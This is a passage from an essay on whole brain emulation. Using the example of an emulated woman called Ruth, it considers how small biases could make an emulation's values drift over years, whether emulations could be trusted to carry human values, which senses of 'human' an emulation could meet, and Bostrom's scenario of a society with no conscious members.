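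The study is evidence about which changes in an emulation Ruth's family would notice and object to, but her survival may depend on something else. Her daughter would probably accept a kind but forgetful emulation more easily than one that remembered every birthday but had become dishonest. That is a reason to test an emulation's character at least as carefully as its memory. However, the relatives in the study were judging people whose bodies they had known for years, and they might doubt a forgetful emulation much more than a forgetful husband.

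### Random noise and steady drift

These patients' values changed because of large disturbances. In an emulation, very small errors could have the same effect if they all pushed in one direction for long enough.

Suppose we could measure how much Ruth trusts strangers on a numerical scale, and that errors shift her emulation's score every day. Noise moves the score up or down at random, typically by 0.1. Bias always lowers it by 0.01. As with errors in a neuron's inputs, only the random shifts partly cancel. After *n* days, the noise typically adds up to 0.1 × √*n*, and the bias to 0.01 × *n*.

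| Days | Typical shift from noise | Shift from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

On the first day, the bias is a tenth of the noise, and nobody would notice it. The two are equal after 100 days. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the bias has moved the emulation ten times as far as the noise typically would. An emulation running at five times human speed would reach that point in five and a half years.

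Chance also shapes people's values in ordinary life. Ruth might have trusted people less if she had taken a job in another town or married someone else. Suppose such accidents shift a living person's values about as much as the noise in this example, typically 10 units in 27 years. The values of an emulation with noise but no bias would then stay within the range Ruth might have developed. With the bias, they would end up about 100 units from where she started. If every emulation had the same bias, they would all become more suspicious, whereas chance makes some people more trusting and others less.

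People's values also change steadily as they age. If Ruth would have become a little more patient every year, an emulation whose patience never changed would be wrong. The relevant bias is the difference between the emulation's trend and the one Ruth would have followed.

Testers could probably detect a trend by running 400 copies for one day. The average of 400 independent daily shifts is accurate to about 0.005 (0.1 ÷ √400), which is half the size of the bias. But the result would not show whether Ruth's own trust would have declined at the same rate.

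Arguments with friends and the pull of old habits may also slow drift. If these influences removed 1 per cent of the accumulated error every day, the shift from bias would level off at 1 unit (0.01 ÷ 0.01) instead of reaching 100, and the noise would settle at about 0.7. Nobody knows whether such influences correct people's values in this way, or how strongly. For friends to correct Ruth's emulation, it would also need to care what they thought, and a faulty model of motivation might have damaged that concern.

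### Whether emulations could be trusted to carry human values

Some people became interested in emulation because they hoped it would make AI safer. An AI trained from scratch might pursue goals that people would hate, but a copied human mind would start with human goals. The discussion of Dalrymple's plan presents uploads as a way to run AI safety researchers faster, and suggests they might be easier to trust than a language model. Schons also hoped at first that AI models which took thought and behaviour directly from human brains might share our values. He says he is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

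If an emulation reproduced the causes and effects in Ruth's brain accurately enough, it would keep her values, and nobody would have to define them or train a machine to imitate them. But they would be only one woman's values, including her grudges. Nobody knows how she would behave if there were a thousand of her, thinking faster than everyone else and holding more power than she ever had. One commenter expects that anyone willing to undergo a destructive scan would be very unusual and possibly a fanatic. Others reply that people who were already dying might volunteer, and that sane people have always risked their lives for causes they believed in.

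**Byrnes's case for reverse engineering.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that builders will have to work out what the parts of the brain do before they can emulate it. One of his examples is breastfeeding, during which a group of neurons fires together every few minutes and sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. The pulses are easy to describe and to reproduce with a program, but researchers took decades to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of the individual cells, even though they knew what result they were looking for.

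In another of his examples, an animal that feels sick several hours after trying an unfamiliar food may avoid that food from then on. This learning seems to depend on chemical changes inside certain neurons, which start within about half an hour of the new taste and last three to eight hours. A modeller who assumed that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds of input would miss these changes, and the model would never learn to avoid the food.

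Byrnes mainly argues that modellers can't tell whether an error in a part matters if they don't know what the part is for. For example, when the simulated flies could not learn to avoid a particular odour, the team found the fault because they already knew roughly how many neurons an odour should activate. Nobody has a comparable figure for whatever makes Ruth loyal to her nephew.

The opposing view, which Byrnes associates with Dalrymple and the economist Robin Hanson, is close to the roadmap's assumption that accurate parts and wiring are enough. The fly model gives this view some support because it correctly predicted feeding behavior. But extending a proboscis takes a fraction of a second, and no model has yet predicted from wiring how an animal's preferences change over months. Both sides want the human connectome mapped, so for now they agree on what to do next.

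Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because a copy that nobody understood would be hard to misuse, since most changes would break it. But builders who understood how its motives worked could replace them. They might give the copy ten times as much cortex and, instead of the usual human drives, a single desire to raise a company's share price. The knowledge needed to preserve Ruth's values would therefore make it easier to build a mind with her intelligence and completely different values.

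Another objection is that researchers will probably build something powerful before they build something human. They might get much of the brain's learning machinery to work while its motives were still missing or wrong, and other developers could build the useful parts into ordinary AI systems. Researchers will also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with trained networks. Training can find a learning rule that works, but many rules work, and few of them would change a person's values the way a human brain does. An emulation with the wrong rule might be just like the person it was copied from for half a minute, then become less like them with everything it learned.

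One participant in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan calls such systems "humanish" and gives two reasons not to worry too much. First, researchers could test whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a living brain's. Second, the participant borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that the easiest way to imitate a mind in many different situations may be to have one. Both are good replies about behaviour over minutes or days, but they do not settle whether the emulation's values would still develop like a human being's after ten years.

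Animal experiments could partly test whether simplified emulations keep the values of their originals. Nobody can do this yet, but researchers could emulate a few hundred mice, give the emulations and a similar group of living mice the same experiences for a year, and compare how the average preferences of the two groups changed. They would not need to know what any particular mouse would have done. The comparison could reveal a bias shared by all the emulations, but not errors specific to one animal.

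Some people want to use emulations to find out what humans would value after thinking about it for a very long time. A lossy emulation is least suitable for this use, because the result depends entirely on values developing correctly. Researchers can also question living people about their values without destroying their brains.

A builder could avoid long-term drift by leaving out lasting plasticity or restarting the emulation from the original scan every morning. Its values could then shift by no more than a day's worth of error. Dalrymple thinks copies that can't learn might still do useful research if people can divide hard problems into small enough pieces, but he is unsure whether they can. He also doubts that even uploads with working plasticity would be enough to save the world from dangerous AI, which is partly why he no longer works on uploading. For Ruth, restarting would preserve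 the values she had on the day of the scan but prevent them from developing. Even if her daughter told the emulation about the expulsion every day, it would favour strict schools again each morning.

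## What would make an emulated mind human

Even if an emulation of Ruth kept her memories and values, people could still disagree about whether it was a human being. Much of the disagreement would be about the word "human". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that the word already has several meanings. Some writers mean every member of our species, which split from its relatives an estimated 150,000 years ago. Others mean only people with the symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting that had fully developed by about 50,000 years ago.

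"Human being" has four relevant meanings for an emulation: a member of a biological species, a descendant of human beings, anything with a human kind of mind, or anyone whom people accept into human social life.

### Membership of a species

A species may not be defined by inner properties alone, as a chemical element is. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. If being human likewise depended only on having the right inner properties, a sufficiently detailed emulation might qualify.

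Most philosophers of biology identify a species by its history rather than by its members' traits. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, quotes Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, who see something close to a consensus on this. Evolution depends on differences between the members of a species, so they need not all share any particular trait. Some people are born without legs or never learn to speak, and no genetic property is common to every human being. All human beings do share a place in one family tree. An organism belongs to *Homo sapiens* because other members of the species produced it by sexual reproduction, so creatures just like us that had evolved on another planet would not belong.

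Under this meaning, no level of fidelity is enough. An emulation at detail level 10 would track every molecule in Ruth's brain, but it would have no parents in the required sense. Neither would an atom-for-atom duplicate of her whole body. *Human Nature* describes one exception, suggested by the philosopher David Hull, in which a synthetic being could count as a member of the species if it had children with ordinary humans. An emulation could do that only if someone gave it a body with working reproductive cells, and those cells would make it a member however crude its brain model was.

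### Descent from human beings

Descent need not be biological. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future AIs will be "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever in us shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and he expects those systems to pass these on to the ones they help build.

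This view requires almost no fidelity. A language model trained on human writing would be a descendant of humanity even though it contains no copy of anyone's brain. Ruth's emulation is more closely connected to a human, since she is something like its only parent, but even an inaccurate emulation would descend from her.

The obvious objection is that descendants can be very different from their ancestors, as humans are from the single-celled organisms they descend from. Hanson accepts that AIs will differ greatly from us, and argues that natural selection favours instincts that make us side with our descendants anyway. But people don't usually value what natural selection favours. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and most men don't want to.

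The philosopher Toby Ord uses a slightly narrower version. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that "humanity", in his definition of an existential catastrophe, includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. A faulty emulation that could not understand reasons for acting well would not count as part of humanity under this definition, even though it would be Ruth's descendant. But Ord chose the definition to suit his subject, and someone could adopt it without thinking that such agents would be human beings in the ordinary sense.

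### A human kind of mind

Many people would care less about where an emulation came from than about what its mind was like. Richard Samuels, as summarised in *Human Nature*, identifies human nature with the mechanisms behind our psychological development and abilities, including vision, memory and learning. Machery, in *Plea for human nature*, identifies it with the generalisations that are true of human beings. Neither account is a test of who is human, and Machery says explicitly that the properties he describes do not define membership of the species. But together the accounts suggest that a human kind of mind would learn, feel and develop in roughly the ways that most people do, and for roughly the same reasons.

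This is close to success criterion 4, which requires the full range of human behaviour and learning ability but no resemblance to any individual. The builder could use typical values for much of the brain, but could not leave out plasticity or the systems behind emotion. Samuels's account is stricter than the criterion in that it concerns mechanisms as well as behaviour. Block's imaginary Martians, who act as we do but process information quite differently, would be intelligent without having a human kind of mind. A human mind in the full sense also needs experience, which success criterion 6b covers.

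Some human beings would fail a psychological test for being human. H.M. could not form new memories of his life, and some patients with prefrontal damage felt little guilt or embarrassment. Nobody doubts that they were human, because they were born to human parents. An emulation was not, so to count as human it might have to be more typical of human psychology than some people are. This is not unfair, because "human" refers to ancestry when applied to these people and to psychology when applied to an emulation.

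### Acceptance in human social life

The philosopher Cora Diamond defends the importance of being human without relying on a list of abilities. In *The Importance of Being Human* (1991), she opposes the argument that ethics should drop "human" and talk about "persons", meaning any beings with the morally relevant abilities. According to that argument, belonging to a biological species has no moral relevance, while abilities such as reasoning may be relevant but would matter just as much in a being of another species.

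Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, discussed a similar argument from Peter Singer. People who justify eating animals by saying that animals are not rational seem committed to allowing the same treatment of humans whose brain damage prevents them from ever learning to speak. Diamond thought this misdescribed why we don't eat people. We name children, hold funerals whatever the dead person's abilities were, and do not regard one another as food, and we learn what a human being is partly by growing up with such practices. Burley (2020), in *We Are Human Beings, and We Value Human Life*, describes how theories that base moral status on abilities struggle to explain our natural concern for people with profound cognitive impairments.

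This approach suggests that how people live with Ruth's emulation could matter more than how its software works. Her daughter might ring it every Sunday, quarrel with it, ask its advice and mourn it if it were lost. Diamond does not claim that being treated this way is enough to make something human, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy while talking to a program of two hundred lines, and whole societies have refused to accept people who were plainly human.

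Success criterion 6a, the nearest match in the roadmap, requires enough fidelity to satisfy the people who deal with the emulation. A good behavioural copy might achieve this. But the criterion mentions jobs, and being accepted as an accountant is different from being accepted as a fellow human being. People don't accept a payroll program as human even though it does work that clerks used to do, while a family completely accepts a newborn baby who can't work at all.

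### A human mind that is nobody's copy

An emulation could have a human kind of mind without being a copy of anyone. For example, a company could scan a thousand people and build one brain from their combined data. Linssen and Koene allow for something like this when they say builders could measure fidelity against "stereotyped brains" instead of an individual's brain.

The company could not just average every measurement. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to about 16. One person has strengths of 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both circuits work. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so the averaged circuit fails. More generally, an average may match no actual case. Philosophy Talk's *Nature vs. Nurture* gives the example of the average American family, which has 1.9 children, though no actual family does. The company would have to find a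 set of values that was typical of people and worked together.

Memories are harder still, because averaging people's memories of a thousand different weddings would not produce a memory of a wedding. The new mind might begin with general knowledge but no memories of its own past. Childhood also shapes the brain. A newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size and grows rapidly while the baby is already seeing and hearing, so the averaged adult brain would carry the effects of childhoods it never had. It would be a new person, who could still learn Portuguese, make friends and dislike being laughed at, and who might well meet success criterion 4.

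An averaged brain could still look like a partial copy of everybody. On the invented scale used earlier, every stranger's brain is at distance 10 from Ruth's. If strangers' brains are also at distance 10 from one another, the average of a large number of them is at a distance of about 7 (10 ÷ √2) from each of them and from Ruth's. The averaged brain would therefore be closer to Ruth's than any stranger's is, although it contained nothing particular to her. In practice, somebody's brain would happen to be closest to the average, but that person would have no better claim than anyone else to have survived as the new mind.

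The opposite case is an emulation that has all of Ruth's memories but only the emotions someone else considered useful. It remembers her wedding and every pupil she taught. It is never bored or lonely, feels no grief, and enjoys only filing accurate tax returns. Her daughter might still regard it as her mother, but its psychology would be so unlike any known person's that it would be doubtful whether its mind was human. If it was not, someone who believes that Ruth could not exist without being human would have to conclude that she had not survived. On Parfit's account, she might have survived if enough psychological connections remained.

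### Five cases

The table applies the four meanings to five systems. The first three are emulations of Ruth, and the behavioural copy is a model trained on her letters and recordings.

| Case | Member of the species | Descended from humans | Human kind of mind | Accepted in human social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular-level emulation | No | Yes, from Ruth | Yes, if a computer can have a mind | Likely among those who knew her |
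| Spiking-network emulation | No | Yes, from Ruth | Uncertain, since it may lack normal emotion or learning | Likely if its behaviour is close enough |
| Emulation that cannot form new memories | No | Yes, from Ruth | Only in part; it fails criterion 4 | Possible, but hard to sustain |
| Behavioural copy | No | Only in Hanson's broad sense | Probably not, since it need not share human mechanisms | Possible, especially at a distance |
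| Averaged human brain | No | Yes, from many people | Yes, if its parts work together and a computer can have a mind | Possible, as a new acquaintance |

More biological detail matters mainly in the column about the mind. Even there, the averaged brain could do better than the spiking-network emulation, which might have Ruth's own wiring but no working model of the chemicals that affect her mood. A project that put most of its effort into reproducing one person could therefore produce a less human mind than a project that ignored individuals.

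In practice, people would have trouble accepting the emulation that can't form new memories. Ruth's daughter could enjoy a conversation with it, but it would have forgotten the conversation by her next visit. H.M.'s carers managed with something similar for decades, but they could see him and look after him, and he could still learn some new skills, unlike an emulation with no plasticity.

### Mattering without being human

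None of these answers determines whether a system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. A dog has moral status without being human in any of the four senses. The tax-loving emulation might have it too, if it could suffer when someone interrupted its work. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that some possible AIs would not differ from us in any morally relevant way, and that their not being human would hardly weaken our duties to them. They add that we would probably owe these AIs more than we owe human strangers, because we had made them.

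Diamond's defence of the human is more compatible with this than it may seem. Someone can think that being human matters in a way no list of abilities captures and still accept that other beings matter for other reasons. People might also make the reverse mistake and accept a behavioural copy as one of the family when it had no experiences and nothing could go well or badly for it. If moral status requires experience, their affection would not give the copy moral status.

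Equal moral status would not always require identical rules. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that machine minds with experiences, desires and the ability to reason could have moral status but might not share many of the biological limits on human welfare. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn against applying human norms unchanged to beings that may differ from us in important ways. Copying is the clearest example. A state can guarantee every citizen a minimum income partly because raising children takes years. An emulation could make a thousand adult copies in an afternoon, and Bostrom calculates that if copying were unlimited, no plausible rate of economic growth could pay for the same guarantee. The state would need a different policy even if the copies' interests counted as much as anyone's.

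### A world with only emulations in it

Some people already talk about uploading as a replacement for having children. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction. Suppose the host was right, and one day the last biological person dies while billions of emulations carry on.

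If "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*, human beings would then be extinct. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that from an impartial point of view, human beings are special because of their intelligence and high capacity for well-being. If successors had both, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not in itself be a catastrophe. How the species ended would still matter. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. The same world of emulations could result from billions of people freely choosing to be scanned at the end of long lives, or from a government forcing everyone to be scanned.

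If being descended from humans is enough, humanity would continue however badly the emulations worked. If a human kind of mind is required, whether humanity continued would depend on how faithful the emulations were and whether their minds stayed human as they learned and copied themselves. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but without complex language, art or science, and she thinks many people would say that humanity had not survived. She adds that if humanity consists in such abilities and achievements, it could also continue without any humans.

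It might not be enough for each emulation to have a human mind, either. Finneron-Burns discusses an example from Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge of earlier ones. Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. A society of emulations that restarted from their original scans every morning would be similar. Even though each could be an excellent copy of a human being, the society would have no history after the day of the last scan.

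Acceptance by society is not a useful test of whether an emulated mind is human if every member of that society is an emulation. The emulations can all accept one another, but so could a society of behavioural copies with no minds.

Bostrom's worry is that a society might go on flourishing after everyone in it had stopped having experiences. He describes how this could happen even if the first emulations were conscious:

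1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds.
3. Uploads start to buy in abilities that they used to have. One rents arithmetic when it does its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually a service that makes its personal decisions.
4. Uploads that keep their whole minds are like people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.
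5. In the end there may be only networks of specialised modules, cleverer than anything alive today, with no conscious being among them.

If the outsourcing uploads grew just 1 per cent a month faster than the whole minds, that would be enough to turn equal populations into a ratio of about 390 to 1 after fifty years (1.01⁶⁰⁰). Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society". It could have economic growth and scientific discoveries, but nobody would benefit. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to the loss of biology.

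The argument depends on two things nobody knows. Consciousness might be necessary for the most efficient kinds of thinking, in which case competition would preserve it. Minds might also work best as bundles of abilities about the size of a human being's, because their parts have to fit together closely. Bostrom accepts this second possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it once engineers are free of the limits of biological neurons. Greaves mentions the further possibility that machines without experience might create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

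If some theories of consciousness are right, emulations on ordinary computers would have no experiences from the start, even without any outsourcing. Once the last biological person died, no one in a society of emulations would be conscious. The emulations would probably still write novels about how it feels to be alive, because they would have inherited our ways of talking.

Bostrom also describes a world in which uploads stay conscious but competition rewards endless repetitive work. They no longer joke, fall in love, play games or bring up children, because those who spend time on these things fall behind. These uploads would still matter morally, but their minds might no longer be human. In a milder version, the number of uploads who still enjoy such things doesn't fall, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Human minds would remain in that world but have less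 and less influence over it.
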